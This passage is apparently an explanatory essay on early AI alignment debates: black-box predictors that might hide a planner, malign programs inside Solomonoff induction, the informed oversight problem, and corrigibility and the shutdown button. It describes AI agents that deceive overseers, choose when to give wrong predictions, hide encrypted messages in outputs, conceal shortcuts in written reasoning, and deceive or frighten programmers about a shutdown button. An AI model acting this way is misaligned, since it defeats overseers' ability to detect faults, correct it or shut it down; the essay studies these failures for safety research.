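Despite these objections, Yudkowsky thought the two of them were "mostly on the same page" in substance about the weak claim. He thought that if a genie could reliably predict its own orders in all cases, and its makers could know this, they could probably turn it into an acceptable pseudo-genie with much less work than building the genie had taken. He also accepted that predicting people well enough was a well-specified problem, as long as "well enough" meant actually accurate and not merely reasonable given past data.

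The remaining disagreement was about which machines people ought to build. Yudkowsky expected that most genies worth building would be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments. Some would be limited this way on purpose, such as the *behaviorist genie* described on Arbital, which understands material objects and technology but does not model human minds in unlimited detail. Such a machine would be less able to manipulate its users and less likely to create conscious simulated people, and so to commit what Yudkowsky called mindcrime, the mistreatment of minds inside a computer. He thought it might be possible to predict a programmer completely, but only by examining the programmer's brain with molecular nanotechnology and accepting some mindcrime.

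Christiano had described his claim as about "one step of ten" in the act-based approach. He claimed only that anyone with a safe genie would have a fairly clear research path to removing most of the human involvement, not that he had such a genie.

Yudkowsky ended his comment by explaining what he thought was behind the whole dispute, though he warned that his explanation might be a strawman. He thought that making a smarter-than-human AI safe on the first try was at least as hard as building a space shuttle in which one O-ring at the wrong temperature lets enormous forces destroy everything. (The failure of a cold O-ring, a rubber seal, destroyed the shuttle Challenger in 1986.) A clever backup system might prevent the disaster, but the backup system must not blow up either. He thought Christiano felt less strongly that enough minor-seeming structural problems add up to "automatic death".

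Christiano agreed that they differed about the probability of doom. He assumed this difference came from other disagreements about humanity's competence, the likely speed of AI progress and the nature of the safety problem. He attributed most of their practical disagreements, such as which problems to work on, to different approaches to research rather than different levels of optimism.

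## Could a trained black box be trusted?

A pseudo-genie, which predicts what a person would say instead of asking them, is only as safe as the system that makes its predictions. Christiano wanted developers to build that system with ordinary machine learning. They would train a large, flexible model until it predicted people well and then use it, perhaps without knowing how it reached its answers. In early 2016, researchers on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum argued over whether anyone should trust such a black box.

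The argument began with a forum post, *Notes from a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems*, which MIRI (2016) listed as new in its 5 March newsletter. The post discusses predictors that can forecast a *consequentialist*, an agent, such as a person, that chooses its actions or thoughts for their expected results. In a passage that IssaRice quotes in *Possibility of act-based agents*, the post argues that a system able to predict a human in a room must use "some kind of consequentialist machinery internally". For example, it might model the person as a roughly rational agent with goals. The post concludes that developers probably need to understand consequentialist reasoning before they can build such a predictor.

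One commenter, who had already discussed this with Soares, argued that developers would presumably learn to build predictors for a wide variety of systems without first understanding every kind, and saw no reason consequentialists should be an exception.

### From predicting a planner to containing one

Christiano replied with a long comment setting out the argument as he understood Yudkowsky and Soares to make it. He warned that nobody was in a position to state it precisely. His reconstruction goes roughly as follows:

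1. People solve hard problems partly by managing their own thinking. They decide which strategy to try, what to concentrate on and what to ignore, according to what they expect to gain. This is consequentialism in a loose sense.
2. Some prediction problems do not require it. For these, developers can use brute force and search through a vast number of possible predictors for one that fits the data. It is unclear where the limit lies. Christiano mentioned a rule of thumb that developers can directly train a model to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.
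3. The behaviour of an intelligent agent is beyond that limit, because the agent may itself be working on any hard problem.
4. A safety proposal that "just" needs a predictor has therefore not necessarily made the problem simpler. If the predictor has to work only in some easy domain, developers could tackle that domain directly. If it has to predict intelligent agents, its task is not easy.
5. Developers who build such a predictor deliberately have to build some kind of consequentialism, which gives them as many chances to kill themselves as building general AI would.
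6. Developers who find the predictor by brute force are in a worse position. It probably still has consequentialism somewhere inside, but they do not know how it works.

The last two steps assume that consequentialism is dangerous wherever it occurs. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* explains that a system has to reason about consequences to arrive at strategies such as deceiving its programmers, building subagents or resisting shutdown, because these are worth pursuing only for what they lead to. The article also warns that optimising any part of a powerful machine hard enough may produce this kind of reasoning unintentionally, just as natural selection for reproduction eventually produced humans who can plan.

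Christiano thought the argument was "mostly right". He expected many thoughtful machine-learning researchers to accept its substance, though perhaps not its wording. He thought nobody would directly train a simple model to solve every problem a person can, but researchers might train one to control other computational machinery that did the hard work. One example is a neural Turing machine, a neural network that learns to read from and write to a separate memory. Training would favour whatever ways of using the machinery produced the desired result, so the finished system would be consequentialist in the sense that mattered.

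### Where Christiano disagreed

He disagreed with Yudkowsky about what this implied for research. In his view, even if a good predictor contains a planner, researchers don't necessarily have to work out a theory of good planning first. He considered several reasons for thinking that they do.

One concern was that a planner with the wrong decision theory or prior might never correct it. Christiano repeated his answer that an act-based agent would defer to people about such settings, and added that nobody had given a strong response to it. A critic could still reply that the wrong settings might do great harm in the meantime. Philosophers and futurists have already come up with some strange hazards, such as blackmail by future superintelligences, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Christiano saw some merit in this but replied that people might handle such hazards about as badly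 as an AI that defers to them. He therefore treated them as a separate problem, and a much less urgent one unless decisions about AI commit humanity for the long term.

He added a third reason almost as an afterthought, and it is harder to dismiss. If researchers do not understand how effective decision-making works, systems whose reasoning they understand will tend to lose out to opaque ones. Alignment might then become much harder, because developers would have to choose between a machine they can understand and one that can compete. Christiano had said he did not find the other two reasons persuasive, but he did not say this about the third.

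Christiano's sharpest criticism was of Yudkowsky personally. He wrote that Yudkowsky kept saying that safety research on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would not carry over to extremely powerful systems, while "consistently avoiding engagement" with one way that deep learning could become a central ingredient of powerful AI. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, to train an agent's choice of which calculation to run next as well as its outward actions, so that the training shapes how the agent thinks. Christiano considered this the most plausible way for deep learning to take on that central role.

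The criticism is persuasive about which systems to study, and Christiano later argued that researchers should try to align existing techniques before worrying about future ones. But the criticism gives no reason to think that such systems would be safe. An agent that used reinforcement learning to learn how to think clearly illustrates the last step in the argument, since it would plan in ways that nobody had designed.

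### Soares's version

Jessica Taylor then joined the discussion and relayed Soares's argument as she had heard it. He wanted an explanation of why a predictor of human planning would work. The predictor might learn the physics of a human being and simulate the person, but this would take far too much computation for any practical system. More plausibly, it would infer the person's goal and use its own planning ability to find a way to achieve it. Its developers could not be confident in the result unless they understood that planning ability, and people who study correct planning run into unsolved problems such as decision theory.

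Taylor had also asked Soares why planning should be different from computer vision, which neural networks were learning without any theory of sight. Soares gave three reasons. Recognising an object does not require a long chain of thought, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it. The human brain recognises objects with something like a neural network. Planning towards the wrong goal is much more dangerous than mistaking one object for another.

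Another participant thought this left out the most likely kind of predictor, a machine-learning system that learns an approximate model of how a person thinks. The model would be far less detailed than a brain simulation but good enough to predict most behaviour. The system would not need a hand-built planning faculty, just as it would not need a hand-built weather faculty to predict the weather. The participant added that people, too, use neural networks to plan.

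Taylor replied with the example of somebody answering a complicated mathematics question. The person breaks it into parts, and a system predicting the (presumably correct) answer may have to do the same. If it breaks the question up badly, it will waste effort on useless thoughts and need an enormous amount of hardware to compensate. She thought this was unclear for questions that take a minute, since shallow pattern recognition might be enough to answer some of them, but clear for questions that take two weeks. A system that can choose its thoughts well enough to predict two weeks of somebody's work must be at least as competent a planner as that person, though its intermediate steps need not look anything like the person's.

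She wrote that she "would be scared" to ask such a system about future questions. It might be very good at planning towards a goal but only mediocre at working out which goal people had. It would predict their plans well in training, but later it might occasionally produce a skilful plan for the wrong goal. She saw internal approval-direction, in which the overseer's approval also governs the steps of an agent's thinking, as an attempt to prevent this by making the agent plan in ways people understood.

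Taylor accepted that training could probably produce planning ability in a system whose builders did not understand how it planned. This narrowed the disagreement considerably, to whether they would need to understand planning to train a *safe* predictor of people who make plans. Soares's argument is more convincing as a warning about trusting such a system than as an argument that developers could not build one.

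### Accuracy and safety

The other participant asked whether a safe predictor was anything more than an accurate one. Taylor said that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but that developers with realistic computing resources might get only a fairly accurate one, which might not be safe. As an extreme example, she imagined that training had produced a system that pursued its own goal by choosing which predictions to output. Its predictions would be correct some of the time and wrong "whenever it is in the consequentialist utility maximizer's interest".

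A system that chooses when to be wrong is much worse than one that is ordinarily inaccurate. A few thousand tests will probably reveal the error rate of a system that is wrong at random in 1% of cases, but a system that chooses its errors can pass them all. Taylor offered this case only as an extreme possibility, and said she was trying to state the best version of an argument she did not fully accept.

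She also described a milder failure, in which a predictor plans with the wrong decision theory. If the person it is predicting is writing a paper on decision theory, it can predict that work only if the right theory is among the hypotheses it can consider. One reply was that a learner with a flawed model should also have access to a closely related model without the flaw. The learner would switch to the corrected model, which predicts better, once it saw examples on which the two models' predictions differed.

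A further comment questioned how far this would go. If predictors can differ in N yes-or-no respects, there are 2ᴺ possible predictors (over a billion for N = 30) but only N individual corrections to make. There may be no single predictor that gets everything right, so a guarantee that the learner corrects any predictable bias would be better than a guarantee that it follows a better predictor if one exists. Even this stronger guarantee covers only biases that show up in the data. A participant also called a wrong decision theory "a really mild failure mode", and argued that a design unable to survive it would have no chance of surviving malignant failures.

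### Christiano's warning of 2014

Christiano had raised similar concerns himself. In his original essay on approval-directed agents, which Arbital preserves, he considered a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and measures their behaviour for signs of intelligence. He thought that it could eventually find a human-level intelligence but would give people only very crude control over what that intelligence did. They might get some kind of goal-directed behaviour by selecting for it. Approval-directed behaviour would be harder, for three reasons:

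- People would have little data about approval to select with.
- They would have no control over the agent's internal workings, which the search would presumably optimise for scoring well on whatever measure of "approval-directedness" it used.
- An agent that maximised reported approval in the test cases might not do so elsewhere. Christiano compared this to human beings, who are not reliable maximisers of reproductive fitness although evolution selected them for it.

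He noted that the shortage of data and unreliable behaviour outside tests were also problems for anyone trying to give an agent a particular goal. Approval-direction had not created these problems, but it could not solve them. He called such a search worrying under any approach to AI safety and thought it "unlikely (though not out of the question)". He thought developers were more likely to use a similar search for single components, such as a navigation system's object-recognition network, and he expected similar difficulties there.

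The 2014 essay and the 2016 comment describe the same danger, but the essay treats it as fairly remote. By 2016, Christiano regarded agents that learn how to think through reinforcement learning as the main case to prepare for. Developers have since moved much closer to the search he thought unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes large language models as "grown, not built" because researchers run training data through a network until they have a working AI, and nobody really knows how it works. Christiano's other two reasons still apply, but the shortage of data about what people want is less severe than he feared because these models learn from a huge amount of human writing.

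### Agents inside the hypotheses

Taylor had suggested that a predictor would be safe if it had enough computing power to be very accurate. One argument for doubting even this concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer could carry out in full.

Solomonoff induction predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves its weight.

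Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes. Suppose these beings realise that somebody elsewhere may be using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. They could try to control the part of their universe that the program outputs. For a long time they would make this output match the data that the predictor sees, so that their program kept its weight. Then, at a critical moment, they would produce output that led the predictor's users to do what the beings wanted.

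The attack works only if such programs outweigh the honest ones. An honest program has to describe our universe and also use extra bits to specify where in it the data come from, such as a particular camera. If the beings' program were ten bits shorter, it would start with 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much weight. Critics later objected that the beings cannot observe which part of their universe the program reads out, so they would mostly be wasting their effort. The reply was that they need to succeed in only a tiny fraction of the programs that contain them, provided that even fewer programs read out the right camera. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate either number.

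A mathematical guarantee limits the total expected error of Solomonoff induction when some program generates the data, but it offers little protection here because it does not limit *when* the errors occur. A hostile program can predict correctly for years and then do its damage with a single wrong prediction. In this respect it resembles Taylor's extreme example of a predictor with its own goal, except that more computing power does not remove the problem here.

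Versions of this worry were circulating by March 2016. The notes on act-based and goal-directed systems already contained a simple one, that if a predictor simulates agents in enough detail, they "might try to break out of the system." Yudkowsky described another in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, last revised on 9 March. Suppose an AI's goals refer to whatever causes its sensory data, such as the programmers who press the keys on its keyboard. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of that AI, each with the same experiences. The AI cannot tell whether it is one of the copies, and because there are so many, it may conclude that it probably is. It would then believe that the superintelligence causes the keystrokes it receives and is therefore the one to obey.

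Yudkowsky called one form of this attack "Christiano's Hack". Christiano had set aside a very similar case in the pseudo-genie discussion a few months earlier, and later in 2016 he developed the argument about beings inside programs at length. So the worry was partly his own, although it counted against designs that depend on prediction.

Yudkowsky recommended that any AI short of a full sovereign should not think about distant superintelligences at all. He also advised caution about designs in which the AI's beliefs about its surroundings could cause a catastrophe without any check that depends on a signal the AI directly receives. People can control such a signal with a physical switch, which a distant superintelligence cannot press. This check could work on a black box, but keeping a system from thinking about a topic is harder because developers would need some way to see or train what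 it thinks about.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real machine learning. In a comment on the later LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a reader objected that its examples start with an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to make predictions, whereas developers actually fit a model to past observations and extrapolate from it. A reply paraphrased the post's answer that the best-fitting model is itself likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's original argument without the other universes. This version is more relevant to trained networks because it requires only a training process that rewards good predictions and a planner that makes them.

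### Learning or solving by hand

On Arbital, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the same question in more practical terms. Yudkowsky had listed safety problems that he thought researchers should solve, such as how to stop an AI from causing large side effects. Christiano hoped AI systems could learn the solutions to nearly all of them.

Christiano used the order "paint all the cars pink" as an example. An act-based agent would treat the order as evidence about which individual steps its user would approve of. The user would care whether a step helped get the cars painted, but also about most of the things on Yudkowsky's list. Christiano expected people to reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent to learn to avoid such effects. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky called this optimism about "special case sense".

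Christiano did not rule out working on some of the problems by hand. Once researchers had set everything up as a learning problem, they could see which parts were both important and hard to learn, and then concentrate on those. He found it strange to begin there, and gave four reasons:

- Once researchers have posed these problems as learning problems, how hard each one is becomes an empirical question. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the answer, but hoped they could agree that it was a matter of evidence.
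- Posing a problem in this way makes it precise. A vague philosophical issue becomes, for example, the task of earning more reward in some training environment.
- Later researchers will have more powerful learning systems and cleverer algorithms. People working now should therefore look for problems that learning cannot solve, and postpone those it might.
- Hand-coding has a poor record against learning. Even probabilistic reasoning, Christiano thought, now looked like something that agents should learn for themselves.

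He also complained that Yudkowsky would concede that something was in a sense "just" a prediction problem, then say that people would have to understand something else before they could solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about predictors has this form.

Yudkowsky did not deny that the question was empirical, but he doubted that it would be answered in time. If simple learning systems behaved badly, Christiano might say that better prediction would fix them, and Yudkowsky would answer that the world might end first. If toy systems seemed to learn a concept perfectly, Yudkowsky would worry again that the tests resembled the training too closely. Christiano might reply that a superhuman system would generalise better and so cope with the greater differences from training that it would meet, but the toy systems would not have tested this critical assumption.

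This answer exposes a weakness in the plan to let experiments decide. People can safely experiment only on weaker systems in familiar situations, but Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about stronger systems in unfamiliar ones. Solutions worked out by hand have the same problem, since people can't fully test those before relying on them either. Yudkowsky hoped that understanding would make up for the limited testing. He suspected that he and Christiano also disagreed about transparency, or, as he put it, about "how likely we are to die like squirrels" using a system whose workings they did not understand even abstractly.

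Christiano's second reason has a similar gap. A reward in a training environment is precise, but it measures safety only if whoever assigns it can recognise unsafe behaviour. The kind of planner Taylor feared might earn full reward throughout training.

Neither man wanted the other to stop. Yudkowsky ended by saying that he was "not against trying both approaches in parallel".

Researchers can now see more of what happens inside trained models but are still far from fully understanding them. They had hoped to match combinations of neurons to concepts, but Astral Codex Ten recounts that by 2024 and 2025, different teams' maps of the same AI disagreed. Using the maps for tasks such as detecting lies generally worked no better than simpler methods, and researchers gave up hope of a single technique that would explain everything. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the leader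 of one research team described its move to testable tasks tied to safety problems in today's models. Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire is more hopeful. He estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of the units examined in one language model have a single main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomed the result but did not think it meant that researchers would soon solve interpretability. This progress supports Christiano on one point, because researchers have learned something about how trained models work without first completing a theory of how an agent should reason. It does not settle whether they could recognise a predictor that was waiting for the right moment to give a wrong answer, and knowing what single units respond to may not reveal what a whole system is planning.

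## Could an overseer judge what a learner had done?

Christiano expected overseers, with help from AI assistants, to be more capable than the systems they trained. In a March 2016 blog post, he explained why this might not be enough to make training safe. Some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, so even a more capable overseer can reward a learner for a bad action. He called this the informed oversight problem.

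Jessica Taylor of MIRI stated the problem formally in *Informed oversight* (Taylor, 2016), an Arbital page that she last edited on 24 March. She called the problem a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents and to other approaches based on reinforcement learning. Christiano had found it in his own plan and Taylor was helping him define it, so this discussion had no opposing sides, unlike the arguments about genies and black boxes.

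### Why a smarter overseer is not enough

In Taylor's setting, a learning agent, A, produces an output y, and an overseer agent, B, looks at y and gives A a reward, B(y). U(y) is the output's true value by B's own standards. B wants A to try its best to produce outputs with a high U, but A is trained only on B(y).

Taylor's condition for this to work is that B(y) be an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A cannot predict in which direction the estimate is wrong. If E_A stands for A's expectation, given everything A knows, the condition is:

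E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)] for every y that A might output.

When this holds, the output with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value, so A can do no better than to work honestly. B may still make mistakes, even large ones, as long as A cannot foresee them. But if A knows that B will overrate a particular output, the reward gives A an incentive to produce it.

B may not meet this condition even if it is more intelligent than A, because it has not necessarily had the thoughts A had while choosing y. For example, if A copied a passage, it knows which book the passage came from. B may be better read and better at reasoning but still not know which of a million books to check.

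MIRI adopted the problem of informed oversight in its machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In it, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) distinguished the problem from *scalable oversight*, which is the problem of supervising a system when human feedback is hard to get. In informed oversight, feedback may be easy to get, but the system is complex and may be deceiving the person giving feedback.

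### The plagiarised novel

Christiano's example was plagiarism. In Taylor and colleagues' version, developers train a system on human novels and ask it to write original ones. Even a system much less intelligent than a person by most measures could copy an existing novel and use a simple rewriting scheme to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would see the copying, but the overseer would first have to find the original.

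Suppose the library holds a million novels and B has time to compare each submission with 100 of them, chosen at random. B will then find the source of a copied novel once in 10,000 attempts, on average. Suppose B would give 0.5 to the best original novel A can write, 0.9 to a disguised classic, and 0 to a novel it recognises as copied. A's expected reward for copying is 0.9 × 0.9999, or just under 0.9. A can therefore know that copying will earn it a much higher reward than original work, even though the true value of the copy is 0.

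The same problem arises in work with higher stakes than writing original novels. An agent that defends a computer network could leave open one weakness that it knows about but its overseer would have to search for.

### A function that nobody can reverse

A sufficiently clever overseer might find the book, so Taylor gave examples in which cleverness is almost no help. They use a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. She chose SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits.

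Suppose U is high for any string y that the function O produces from an input beginning with three ones, so that y = O(111x) for some x. A can pick an x and compute a good y almost instantly. B sees 256 bits that look random. If x is 100 bits long, B would have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ inputs (about 10³⁰) to find out whether y qualifies. B therefore has no good way to reward a good string more than a bad one.

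Taylor also reversed the example, so that U is high for strings that do *not* equal O(111x) for any short x. A is supposed to output a random string, which will almost certainly qualify. But A could instead pick a short x at random and output O(111x), and B could not tell the difference.

The reversed example resembles steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking data. A has to produce pictures of cats whose lowest-order bits should be random noise. A could instead fill those bits with a message to a third party, encrypted with that party's public key. B knows the public key but lacks the private key needed to read the message, so it can't tell the encrypted bits from noise and must give clean and tampered pictures the same score.

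### Proving an answer good and proving it bad

In a comment beneath Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a reader pointed out that these examples differ in what A could prove. When U rewards strings of the form O(111x), A can justify its answer by revealing x, and B can check it by computing O(111x) once and comparing the results. In another of Taylor's examples, A solves a sudoku puzzle with many solutions and outputs only part of its answer. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions will not match A's partial answer. A can prove that its answer is valid by filling in the remaining squares. In both cases, B can refuse to reward A without proof, and an honest A will supply it.

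With steganography and the reversed example, there is no short proof that an output is good. A guilty agent could prove its guilt by revealing x or the hidden message, but an innocent agent has nothing comparable to show. Similarly, one book is enough to prove that a novel is plagiarized, but proving that it is original would mean comparing it with every other book.

The commenter expected realistic cases to involve many arguments on both sides, and asked how an overseer could obtain the negative ones. This is a more precise version of Christiano's problem. An agent will volunteer evidence in favour of its own work, and the overseer has to give it an incentive to volunteer the unfavourable evidence too.

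### Watching the agent think

The most direct remedy is to let B see A's reasoning as well as its output. B would watch A choose x, or open a particular novel, and would know everything relevant that A knew. This would solve the problem in every example above.

Taylor objected that B would have to understand something about how A's mind is built, and she wanted a solution that assumed much less. This is especially a problem for Christiano, who hoped to use trained systems whose workings nobody understood. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the tools available in 2016 for explaining a system's decisions. One tool fitted a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour on similar inputs, which showed a person the features that mattered most to the decision. They thought such tools were a good first step, but that none yet dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors.

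Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which an overseer can read without understanding the network underneath. But this works only while the model has no incentive to change what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any product, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the drop. An overseer who rewards reasoning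 for looking honest may therefore lose evidence of the model's shortcuts.

### Paying for a report

Christiano suggested that A should produce a report along with each output, to help B evaluate it. For a novel, the report might list the books it borrows from. B would reward A for the novel and for how informative the report was.

The two rewards conflict. We can show this with the earlier illustrative ratings if we ignore the tiny chance that B finds the source unaided and suppose that B gives a bonus for a report that reveals something important about the novel.

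| What A does | Rating of the novel | Total with a bonus of 0.5 | Total with a bonus of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes an original novel, with nothing to reveal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copies a novel and conceals the source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copies a novel and reveals the source | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A copies with either bonus, but it keeps quiet about it when the bonus is small and copies in order to confess when the bonus is large. No bonus makes the original novel the best choice, because A can always earn 0.9 by copying in secret. The commenter on Arbital made the general point that an agent that chooses the action and is also rewarded for information will choose actions that leave it with a lot to report.

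The overseer could instead use a separate informant. *How to buy a truth from a liar*, an essay on dealing with self-interested informants, proposes rewarding them for evidence that changes the buyer's mind. A dishonest buyer could hear the evidence and pretend to be unmoved, so the buyer commits in advance to act on their present belief unless better evidence arrives. Such an informant has no stake in the novel's rating, but because it did not write the novel, it may know no more than B does about where the text came from.

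Taylor and colleagues also argued that nobody knew what a report should contain. A list of sources exposes plagiarism but not steganography. Developers would also need a form of report open-ended enough to expose any misbehaviour they had never thought of but that a system might engage in.

William Saunders later tried to remove the conflict between the two rewards. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, posted in May 2017, he proposed that B rate each action before reading its explanation, but using every explanation it had already read. B would reward an explanation only if it contained something new. The first time A copies a novel and confesses, it receives the full 0.9 as well as the bonus, so it loses nothing by confessing. B now knows the trick, so if A tries it again, B rates the novel poorly and gives no bonus for the confession. Because each action is a separate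 episode, A has no reason to save its confessions for later.

Saunders listed the weaknesses of his scheme. A earns the bonus only once for each type of explanation, so it gets very little practice at explaining. It may also learn to carry out a deception well before it learns to explain it, and in the meantime B cannot tell that anything is wrong. Some deceptions may have no explanation that helps B recognise the next case. The scheme also gives A full reward the first time it takes each bad action, which is tolerable for a plagiarised novel but not for an irreversible action.

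### Rare checks and heavy penalties

Saunders's other main proposal, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, does not rely on confession. He accepted that B will usually miss bad behaviour and made the penalty large enough to compensate, quoting Jeremy Bentham's 1789 rule that a punishment has to grow as it becomes less certain. B compares each submission with a few random books and, if it finds copying, imposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of finding it. If B catches the plagiarised novel once in 10,000 attempts, a penalty of slightly over 9,000 brings A's expected reward for copying below zero.

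In theory, this solves the plagiarism case, and Saunders showed that it also works in a toy model from Christiano's post. He thanked Patrick LaVictoire and participants in MIRI's summer fellowship for their comments on the idea. But the solution depends on A understanding the penalty. A system that learns only from experience could submit 1,000 plagiarised novels and still have a 90% chance of never being penalised, in which case it would learn to plagiarise.

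An agent that does understand the penalty may become too timid. Saunders imagined A choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post, with a 1% chance in each case of accidentally repeating somebody else's work. An accidental repetition about Shakespeare might match any of 100 existing studies, which gives B about a 1% chance of noticing. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 9,000, or 0.9, enough to wipe out the reward for an excellent essay. If only one existing text could match the essay on the blog post, the expected loss is 0.009. A therefore writes about the blog post, even if B would much rather read about Shakespeare. Worse, A learns to prefer work whose faults, if it has any, are hard to find.

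The scheme also needs a pool of possible clues certain to include one that exposes the offence. For plagiarism, the pool is the library. For deception in general, Saunders considered drawing random pieces of advice from all strings up to some length. Most would be gibberish, but he noted that a few might persuade B that safe actions were forbidden.

### Rewarding variety

If many outputs look equally good to B, A may arbitrarily settle on a bad one. A different proposal, *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, posted on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, would reward A for the variety, or entropy, of its outputs as well as for their ratings. A would then have to spread its choices across all the outputs that B rates highly rather than concentrate on bad ones.

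A commenter, almost certainly Christiano because he refers to "my post" on the problem, gave two reasons for doubt. First, bad outputs may greatly outnumber good ones. A sound plan has to get every step right, but a plan with one subtle bug can vary in every other step, so an agent that varies its choices widely will mostly produce plans with bugs. Second, somebody has to measure the variety. A second model could try to estimate how often A produces each output, but it would be no better than B at telling good outputs from bad ones, so it could not detect that A was producing only bad ones.

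The proposer suggested having A generate its outputs by steps that can be run backwards, which would make it possible to calculate how varied the outputs are. The commenter asked whether this would fail for a one-way function, which is designed so that nobody can run it backwards. The proposer agreed that it would.

Taylor had reached a similar result with a simpler fix for her reversed example. B could require A to generate its string in a provably random way, for instance from coin flips that B supplies. The fix works for random strings, but she did not see how to extend it to very different problems.

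Saunders also sketched an experiment in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. A must change some data as little as possible while preventing anyone from recovering a sensitive fact from it. B tries to predict the fact, and A gets a higher reward the worse B does. The gap between U and B(y) is easy to see here because A can get the full reward by hiding the fact from B in a way that someone else could still decode. Developers could measure the gap by giving the altered data to a stronger predictor.

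None of these remedies worked in general, and Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that researchers did not yet know what sort of guarantee would justify confidence in an overseer's assessments. Christiano later said that by the end of that year he no longer considered informed oversight the most serious problem for his approach. The problem still had no general solution, however, and an overseer relying on his approach would still have needed an answer to it.

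## Would such an agent accept correction?

An overseer who cannot see everything a learner knows will sometimes reward the wrong behaviour and find out only later. The harm depends partly on whether the learner then lets people change it or turn it off. MIRI's researchers and Christiano both called this willingness *corrigibility*. MIRI's researchers wanted a design that would accept correction even if its makers had given it the wrong goals, while Christiano thought that an agent trained to do what its overseer approves of would accept correction because the overseer would approve of that too.

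### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked on MIRI's version with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI announced the result in *New paper* on 18 October 2014, and the four published it at a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from the familiar problem that an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to keep it. If an agent maximises a utility function U (a rule that scores outcomes) and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*, it has a reason to hide the difference from them.

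They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and listed four signs as a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

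Soares and colleagues were not satisfied with penalising deception and manipulation. A penalised agent still benefits if its programmers wrongly believe that U is U*, so it has an incentive to look for ways to mislead them that its definition of deception doesn't cover. They objected to the agent searching for such ways at all, even if the search was bound to fail. If a toaster burns the bread, they wrote, its designers should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Christiano similarly wanted an agent that would never start looking for errors in its overseer's judgment.

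The other remedy was to make the agent uncertain about its goal. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and assume they can complain if it does something alarming. The agent may try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist any attempt to turn it off to stop the drugging, because it has no doubts about the instruction that led it to drugs.

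Soares and colleagues then studied correction in miniature. An agent acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. U_N is their first and possibly mistaken attempt to describe what they want done, and U_S rewards shutting down. They need to combine these into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if somebody presses the button.
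2. U gives it no incentive to prevent this.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious combination is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. To see what goes wrong, suppose that the agent can earn 10 points by working normally and that there is a 50% chance of a press. It can also reduce this chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers, or raise it to 90% by alarming them. Either costs it 1 point of its earnings from normal work. (The figures are illustrative.)

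| Points for shutting down | Expected score if it works normally | If it prevents a press | If it provokes a press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent deceives its programmers to stay on. If it is too high, the agent frightens them into turning it off, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. In this example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 points is safe, but the range shrinks towards 10 as manipulation gets easier. A fixed reward also goes out of date, because an agent that wins the lottery, for example, then has more to lose from a shutdown.

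### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong had invented a technique called *utility indifference*, which adjusts the reward as the agent's prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, U equals U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does. Here a₁ is the agent's first action, and the correction f is:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

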